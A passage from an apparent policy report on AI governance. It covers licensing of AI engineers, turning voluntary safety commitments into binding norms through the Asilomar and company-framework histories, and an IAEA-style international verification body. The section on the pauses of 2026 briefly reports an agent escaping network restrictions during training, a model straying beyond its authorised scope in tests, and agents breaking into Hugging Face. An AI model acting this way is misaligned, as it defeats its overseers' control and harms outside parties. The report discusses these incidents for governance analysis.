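Professions can use licences to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes. Law and Kim found that early American licensing laws restricted entry in only four of the eleven occupations they studied, but those four included physicians and dentists, whose laws had the most force. In AI, a board run by the leading developers' staff could design the qualification around those developers' methods. A narrow licence or a board with a majority of outsiders would limit that harm.

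The ACM's objection that the knowledge is too unsettled applies even more strongly to AI. An examination that takes three years to update would cover models that developers had already replaced. Examiners could instead test skills that stay useful longer, such as designing a fair trial or spotting what a test has missed. They should also state plainly that a licence does not guarantee a safe model.

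A licence can also expose its holder to lawsuits. Knight and Leveson noted that American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. They feared that licensing would let judges, juries and insurers decide what counts as good engineering, and that insurance might cost an engineer as much as $50,000 a year. Law and Kim found that medical licensing increased malpractice suits, apparently because it made the expected standard of care clearer. Exposure to lawsuits is partly an advantage for AI safety, since it gives people outside the company a way to enforce the duty. But few engineers would sign if they might have to pay for a catastrophe themselves, so the employer should carry the insurance.

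Opponents of the Texas licence warned that companies would leave the state. In 2002, a member of the committee advising the Texas board wrote in Communications of the ACM that he knew of no evidence that any had. This is weak reassurance, because a licence held by 44 people gave companies little reason to move. A duty to sign off releases would be harder to escape, since it could apply to any model sold in the country, wherever its engineers worked. But it would not stop a developer from training and using a dangerous model entirely abroad.

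The hardest objection is that AI systems may do most of the engineering before the profession exists. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), Wilensky wrote that a profession's knowledge must be neither so vague that laymen share it nor so specific that it is "easily programmed". The AI Futures forecasters expect an automated coder before anyone could complete eight years of training. If they are roughly right, a licence for people who write code could be obsolete before the first trainees qualify for it.

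Automation strengthens the case for a human signatory, because an AI system has no career to lose and a court cannot hold it responsible. But it also makes the signatory's job harder, because one person cannot read millions of lines of machine-written code and will depend on tests that other AI systems may have designed and run. The signatory should therefore be free to refuse to sign if nobody understands the model well enough, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

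## Turning voluntary commitments into norms

An engineer who refuses to approve a model's release is in a much stronger position if people across the industry already think releasing such a model would be wrong. AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, but a promise becomes a norm only when people expect every developer to keep it and think less of one that does not.

### How norms spread

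*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how new standards of conduct spread among states. Advocates, called "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade a few governments. If enough join, the norm reaches a tipping point and others follow quickly, even without domestic pressure, because their leaders want the approval of other states. Finally, the norm becomes a habit that people no longer debate, as with women's right to vote.

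Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm seldom reaches its tipping point before a third of countries have adopted it. Women's suffrage took 82 years to get there, counting from the American campaigners' meeting at Seneca Falls in 1848. Only twenty countries had given women the vote by 1930, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Support for the ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 countries in May 1997 to 124 by December. Which countries join also matters. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country that had none.

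Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can yet explain why norms tip or predict when they will. Many never do, including the ban on alcohol that many suffrage campaigners also wanted. Companies also differ from states because a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, whereas a government that gave women the vote lost nothing to neighbours that did not. Among six frontier developers, a third is only two companies, and their commitment offers little protection if any of the other four can release the dangerous model.

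Their advice on recognising a norm is more useful. Good behaviour is weak evidence, because a company may behave well when it costs nothing. Excuses are better evidence. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them. Applied to AI developers, the three stages suggest the following evidence:

| Stage | Evidence that a norm has reached it | Evidence that it has stalled |
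|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | A few developers make a specific promise that costs them something, and urge others to match it | The promise is so vague that nobody could tell if a company broke it |
| Tipping point | Developers that had resisted adopt it without a new law, and those that break it make excuses | Companies add exceptions for whatever their rivals do |
| Habit | New staff learn it as part of the job, and nobody suggests dropping it in a race | Every close race reopens the question |

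Clear norms tend to spread better than vague ones. Norms against physical harm to innocent people also tend to spread well, especially when few steps separate the act from the harm. A promise not to release a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen is therefore more likely to spread than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Vermeer suggests that the kind of governance used for genetic engineering could suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a cancer-causing gene could spread through the population and urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz abandoned the experiment. Two years later, Yi (2025)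 recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog genes in bacteria. Their experiment showed scientists that the method, known as recombinant DNA, might work with almost any gene.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven signatories, although they had as much to gain from continuing as anyone.

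The promised conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Its 155 participants, including 21 journalists, voted on a draft by show of hands. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records overwhelming support for resuming most of the work with physical containment (secure laboratories) and biological containment (microbes too weak to survive outside them). The conference's second principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

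The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and set laboratory conditions for the rest. They came five years after Pollack's warning and two years after the published letter.

### Why scientists kept to it

The field was small enough to fit into one conference hall. Its members reviewed one another's papers and would have heard if someone cheated. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a Western European counterpart, a standing committee on recombinant DNA that the European Molecular Biology Organization ran from 1975 to 1980.

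The NIH could also withhold money. Its guidelines were never regulations, but *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution with any federal funding for this research must apply them to all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. One careless laboratory could endanger the grants of others at the same institution. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants and his position as head of a division after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval in 1980. According to *Pathogen Security*, institutions without government money also came to use the guidelines, which suggests that the norm had spread beyond those the NIH could penalise.

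There was commercial interest in recombinant DNA before the guidelines came out, although people often say there was little commercial pressure. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. There was little pressure from products, since the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet.

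Discipline weakened once laboratories began racing to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them, and the university investigated only after rumours spread. A writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory found it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech built the insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict. Yi presents this as a way round the rules, but it also avoided the hazard they addressed, because a synthetic gene carries no unknown animal or viral DNA.

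The voluntary pause lasted only seven months and took place before anyone had a product to sell. Later, when there was a lot of money to be made, laboratories followed the rules mainly because they could lose their funding.

### Loosening the rules

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. Biologists had found that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a dangerous animal gene was less likely to work in a bacterium by accident. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. People who hoped to profit from the technology also wanted looser rules, and Yi thinks they helped to get them. Because the evidence and the commercial interests both favored looser rules, it is hard to know which mattered more.

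The NIH's advisory committee, formed in 1974, moved on to human gene therapy and reviewed its first protocol in 1989. Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, report that by the late 2010s only about 1% of protocols needed its review. The NIH ended those reviews in 2019 and left clinical oversight mainly to the FDA. A successor panel advised on new biotechnologies until its last meeting in September 2025, after which the government closed it to save money.

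Scientists probably found strict rules easier to accept in 1976 because they could expect the NIH to loosen them if the danger proved small. AI developers might accept strict limits on similar terms. But AI models, unlike *E. coli*, become more capable every few months, so evidence that one generation is safe is only weak evidence that the next will be.

### The gene-edited babies

The organisers of Asilomar kept human genetic engineering and military uses of the technology off the agenda. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss the wider social consequences, but decided against it. The norm later proved weakest on the two excluded subjects. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos, and a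 third child with an edited genome was born later.

Scientists had already tried to extend the norm to editing human embryos for reproduction. *Trust in Science* describes how supporters of a voluntary ban cited Asilomar as their precedent, and some of them had led the original effort in the 1970s. He Jiankui edited embryos and started a pregnancy anyway. He had private money, so funding agencies had little hold over him, and the Chinese rules that forbade the work carried no penalty. At least one American scientist knew of the pregnancy months before the news broke and did not make it public.

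Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime. A norm can thus be strong enough to disgrace those who break it and to guide legislators on what to ban, yet still fail to stop a determined person who expects to be famous. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, but releasing a dangerous model's weights could harm far more people.

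### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by the end of 2025 about a dozen had done so. Those publications are weak evidence of a tipping point, because publishing a framework is much easier than acting on it when a model crosses a capability threshold.

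Companies have also faced few consequences for breaking their promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google suffered no penalty.

Anthropic's original framework contained a much more demanding promise, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped it and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rewritten policy largely replaces that promise with a commitment to publish roadmaps and risk reports. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the old wording. Rivals did follow one another here, but towards weaker promises. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception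 in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's change, companies were pausing anyway. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions, and the company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

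These decisions were a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a framework, particularly the cancelled release. But continuing would also have hurt OpenAI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a company under investigation has selfish reasons to fix its security. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and no one could have punished it for restarting too soon. Other developers paused over problems of their own, and there is no sign that any did so because OpenAI had.

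Mark Zuckerberg provided better evidence of a norm. In September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but he also pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, his mention of the delay suggests that he thought people expected such caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for industry coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. The only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was admitting the embedded evaluators, who do not slow development. Sam Altman agreed about pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But endorsing a slower pace is easy when no one has specified a speed, and none of the three made a binding promise to train more slowly, so pacing is still at the stage of advocacy.

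### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

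The accord has done better than any earlier promise at getting rivals to join, since it covers the leading American developers, though no Chinese ones. It is also easy to keep because it does not limit what a company may build. It has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced deadlines for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. These deadlines make a breach visible, because from January journalists can ask each signatory to name its auditor. A government task force is due to report on AI's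 risks and opportunities around the start of February. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Existing law might already punish some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and from the late 1990s it used that power against websites that broke their own privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is now investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. He could in principle treat a false claim about safety testing the same way, but companies would then learn to promise less. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's task force, and the president prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing".

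### How California made a promise binding

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models and made developers open to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then based SB 53 largely on what the leading companies were already doing. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, 27 months after Anthropic published the first safety framework.

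| What companies did voluntarily | What SB 53 requires of large frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework and changed it at will | Publish a framework, follow it, and give reasons for any material change within 30 days |
| Published a safety report with a new model, sometimes late | Publish the report no later than the model's release |
| Disclosed serious incidents when they chose to | Tell the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

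Companies that had already published frameworks had little to lose from the law and something to gain, because it would hold less careful rivals to the same practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Legislators could also copy wording that the companies had already tested, which is much easier than inventing a duty and guessing what compliance would cost.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework contains. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it required only that Anthropic publish the new framework and the reasons for the change. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also trivial for a company with billions in revenue. To make a pause binding, legislators would have to write the danger threshold and the duty to stop into the statute, but the industry has no settled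 practice on either for them to copy.

### Whether promises fail or lead to laws

Sceptics of voluntary commitments can point out that Anthropic dropped its pledge before the pledge had ever required it to stop, and that scientists in the insulin race ignored rules that members of their own field had asked for. They can argue that competition will lead people to break any promise that matters. Supporters can reply that companies' frameworks became law in California within three years, that New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, and that the outside audits in the accord resemble those in the FRONTIER Act.

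Developers have mostly kept promises to publish and to test, and legislators have been able to copy them into law. But developers have dropped promises to stop training or release, or made them depend on what rivals do. People who want lasting institutions should therefore seek voluntary commitments on disclosure, testing and audits first, because a few years of practice will make for a better statute. For training and release, they should seek legal powers from the start, because waiting for a norm will probably waste time.

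A successful voluntary commitment can also take the place of a law. Several bills to regulate recombinant DNA failed in Congress in the 1970s, partly, according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, because the NIH guidelines were working. Researchers had partly intended this. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that they had feared "crippling restrictions". Relying on guidelines instead of a law did little harm, because the experiments turned out to be safe and the NIH controlled the funding. AI may not turn out to be safe, and no agency funds most AI research.

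A government could partly replace the NIH's leverage by buying AI only from developers that keep their commitments throughout the company, including in models they never sell to the state. This would work best while federal contracts are valuable enough that developers don't want to lose them. Legislators could also keep the accord from becoming a reason to do nothing by passing its four layers as a law that takes effect on a fixed date, perhaps two years away. Companies could use that time to show which parts work, and a signatory that quietly stopped complying would benefit only until the law took effect.

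## Building an international body

American and Chinese regulators can each stop companies in their own country from releasing a dangerous model, but they have no power over companies in the other. Each government will be tempted to go easy on its own developers unless it can tell whether the other is restraining theirs. An international body could provide that assurance, but building one is slow. In the case of nuclear technology, inspectors gained strong powers to look for secret programmes 51 years after the first plan for international control.

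### Five jobs, and which need a treaty

People who call for an international AI agency may want it to do very different things, only some of which need a treaty (a written agreement that binds states under international law).

| Job | Existing example | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies set up in 1988 | No |
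| Set standards | The Basel Committee, through which central banks agree on rules for banks | No, unless the standards are to bind states |
| Verify promises | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons | Yes, in practice |
| Respond to emergencies | The hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963 | Not for a hotline, but yes for a duty to report accidents or a power to order a halt |
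| Share benefits | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries | Not for voluntary gifts, but yes for a guaranteed share |

Verification is the hardest job to do without a treaty. A government can invite foreign inspectors whenever it likes, but it can also send them home, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so even the new Democratic majority of 56 would need eleven Republicans. Negotiators sometimes weaken an agreement to avoid that vote. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which contained few legal obligations so that the president could join without the Senate.

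Governments accept a duty to report accidents much more readily than they accept inspectors. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others of any accident that could spread radiation across its borders. It took effect a month later. An AI version could cover stolen model weights and systems that escape their developer's control. Diplomats should draft it before the next serious incident, so that a complete text is ready when governments are willing to act.

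Shared benefits are the main thing most countries would gain by joining an international body. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Countries with no frontier developer of their own will want a guarantee against losing access in this way.

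### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. In March, an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The committee doubted that inspectors could keep up with rival national programmes, but if only the authority were allowed to mine uranium, any other mining would be an obvious violation.

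Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no state could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In December the commission voted for Baruch's plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

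*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the plan looked to the Soviet Union like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both may be right, but the second is more useful for drafting an AI proposal, because the drafter can change the order in which the sides make concessions. A plan that left American companies in the lead while Chinese ones opened their data centres to inspectors would probably fail in the same way.

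In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in which governments would give nuclear material to a new agency, which would supply it for power stations and medicine. The IAEA opened in July 1957 with two tasks, spreading civil nuclear technology and checking that nobody used it for weapons. States that wanted the technology had a reason to accept the checks.

That bargain also spread the means to make bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency that offered powerful models in return for inspection would run the same risk, and it could not take back a model it had shared.

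### What inspectors could check at each stage

| Date | Years since founding | What IAEA inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0 | Nothing, until a state made an agreement with the agency |
| 1961 | 4 | Small reactors and materials that a state or its supplier had placed under agreement |
| 1971 | 14 | All the nuclear material declared by a state that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons and signed a safeguards agreement |
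| 1991 | 34 | Anything in Iraq, by order of the Security Council after a war |
| 1997 | 40 | Signs of undeclared activity, in states that accept the Additional Protocol |

Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept checks on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, but they did not have to accept the same checks. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

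The IAEA's board approved the model agreement for full safeguards in 1971. Inspectors under these agreements work much like accountants:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be zero, but it never is, because no measurement is perfect. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

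The bigger weakness was that inspectors mostly checked only what a state had declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings on the site they had been visiting.

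Governments took six years to respond with new permanent powers. Under the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, a state must also declare its uranium mines and the factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice or less and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. But the protocol binds only the states that accept it, and more than 140 have. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021.

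An international body may be able to detect a violation but not stop it. In 1992, IAEA laboratories found that samples from North Korea did not match what the country had said about its plutonium. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could only report the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

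It is hard to know how much the IAEA has achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances, the cost of a weapons programme and American pressure on friendly governments must account for much of the difference. But inspectors let a country prove that it has kept its word. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and then opened its records to the IAEA, which could confirm that the programme was over.

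If an AI agency opened in 2030 and followed the IAEA's timetable, it would start checking all declared activity in 2044 and would not gain strong powers to look for hidden activity until 2070. The first date falls early in the medium-term range, and the second falls well after it.

Two governments that both want inspection can move much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in December 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, and by July 1988 their inspectors were visiting each other's bases. The talks had taken about six years, far less than 40 years. AI verification would need to start with a small group of countries to be ready in time.

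### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history to advise on AI, then checked the reference lists for more. The review includes the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, discussed a nuclear case or theory in some depth, and made recommendations. These criteria excluded critics who reject the analogy without studying a nuclear case, so the review cannot show how many experts find it useful.

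The 43 works deal with four subjects: the early control of a new technology, security between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Hatz finds that they use the analogy in ways that don't require AI to resemble a bomb. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to describe a world where rivals hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss by showing that governments once took similar ones seriously.

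The nuclear comparison is weakest for inspection. Inspectors can measure uranium because it is a physical material, but software is easy to copy and hard to see. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than international bodies do, and no event has persuaded governments of its danger as Hiroshima did with the bomb. Baker, in one of the 43 works, is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and engineers prepared the methods in advance.

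Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, gives three conditions under which a nuclear-style regime may suit AI. The AI must pose serious risks of broad harm, take substantial resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that someone can monitor and control.

The first condition looks plausible after the incidents of 2026, although governments do not agree about it. President Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The second holds for training a frontier model but not for running a stolen copy. The third holds for now, as a rough calculation shows. A typical AI chip of 2024 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds. To reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that time, a developer would need:

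10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling, these would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Inspectors could also borrow the IAEA's accounting method and compare the work a data centre's chips could have done with the work its owner declared. A 1% error at the plutonium plant would hide enough plutonium for ten bombs a year, but at a centre with 100,000 chips, a 1% error over 90 days would hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, only 3% of the threshold.

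This advantage will probably shrink. A bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1957, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, 1,000 chips would be enough after five years, and the entire training run could fit within the 1% error. Chip inspections would therefore be useful for a limited time, and starting them soon would gain the most time.

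### One central body or several

Cihon and colleagues use the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to ask whether one organisation should govern AI internationally or several should share the work. They apply six criteria:

| Criterion | Which it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization is so strong that environmental treaties avoid conflicting with its rules |
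| Cost and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements make it expensive for poorer countries to take part |
| Speed and adaptability | Several | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, but 125 countries took 91 months in the round that began in 1986 |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Several | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement to include the United States |
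| Choice of forum | Depends on the design | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a ban on land mines, but rich countries also moved talks on intellectual property to forums that suited them |
| Coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged into one system, but only after decades |

Poor coordination can do damage. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to correct this. But a weak central body can prevent better arrangements. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed one "a fate worse than fragmentation" and suggest expiry dates and regular renegotiation as safeguards. They expected the work to remain divided among several bodies for the time being, and wanted someone to monitor whether those bodies contradicted one another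 or left gaps.

Two criteria favour each side and two could go either way, but counting them settles little because each matters more for some jobs than for others. Several bodies can assess the science, so that if a government or company captures one, the others can say so. Verification suits a single body, since states would otherwise choose the most lenient inspector. That body can start with few members because few countries have a frontier developer or make advanced chips. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the real obstacle may be rivalry between powerful states, which no institutional design can remove.

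Regroup Playbook's newsletter article *Look to the Skies* suggests that civil aviation is a better model for governing AI than nuclear weapons, because AI is already part of daily life and aviation's rules have helped that industry grow. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national regulators, and a country can bar airlines from places with poor oversight. Governments could similarly bar AI models from countries whose regulators failed an audit. This would put pressure on companies that sell abroad, but not on a secret military project. It might also be slow, since the organisation began in 1947 but did not start compulsory audits until 1999.

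### What exists in December 2026

| Body | Jobs it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assesses the science | A right to see developers' models or records |
| UN Global Dialogue | None of the five directly, though governments can discuss all of them | Power to decide anything |
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses the science | Any role in making policy |
| Network of national institutes | Helps to set standards by comparing ways of testing models | China, and any power over developers |
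| US-China dialogue | Emergency contact, and perhaps shared testing practice | Published rules and any means of checking them |

Scientific assessment has come furthest. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in November 2023. About 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created its own panel of 40 experts in August 2025, and Bengio now co-chairs it. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's membership.

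The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven subjects, from the economy to culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a lot for 40 people to follow. The panel has been more useful on a narrower subject, the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its short study, issued in September, two months after the attack, found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Such studies could develop into an international accident investigation service if developers had to give the panel their records.

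The Global Dialogue, open to every UN member, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in May 2027. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December. Governments have brought many incompatible plans to the UN. Regroup Playbook lists, among others, Türkiye's proposal for a convention, Singapore's for a framework convention and Britain's for global principles.

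The network of national institutes began in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the European Union, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model, which is useful groundwork for a standard. Most members, including Britain's institute, depend on developers' consent for access to models.

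On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none from the United States or China. More than 30 countries now support the call. Its two organisers differ on where the work should happen. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thinks the smaller G7 and G20 groups are more focused, according to an interview relayed by DCNews in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

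In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

The United States and China could do more than any of these bodies because they have most of the leading developers. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing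 advanced models, and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower written promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. None of these reports describes a formal session of the dialogue.

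The incident channel is still worth having, and it doesn't need a treaty. It will have failed if the next serious incident becomes public before either government has used it. The promise about military decisions is much weaker, because neither side could tell whether the other had kept it.

So far nobody is verifying anything, and nobody has agreed how to. In their open letter from July, which nearly 1,400 people have now signed, AI company employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The United States and China could begin as the Americans and Soviets did in 1988, when their scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan to try out their instruments, two years before a treaty limiting the size of such tests took effect. They could let each other's engineers count the chips and check the declared work at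 one civilian data centre in each country. Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use the meeting to approve a trial for 2027. The trial would show which measurements work and what each side insists on keeping secret, which negotiators need to know before they can write inspection rights into a treaty.

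## Keeping institutions competent and independent

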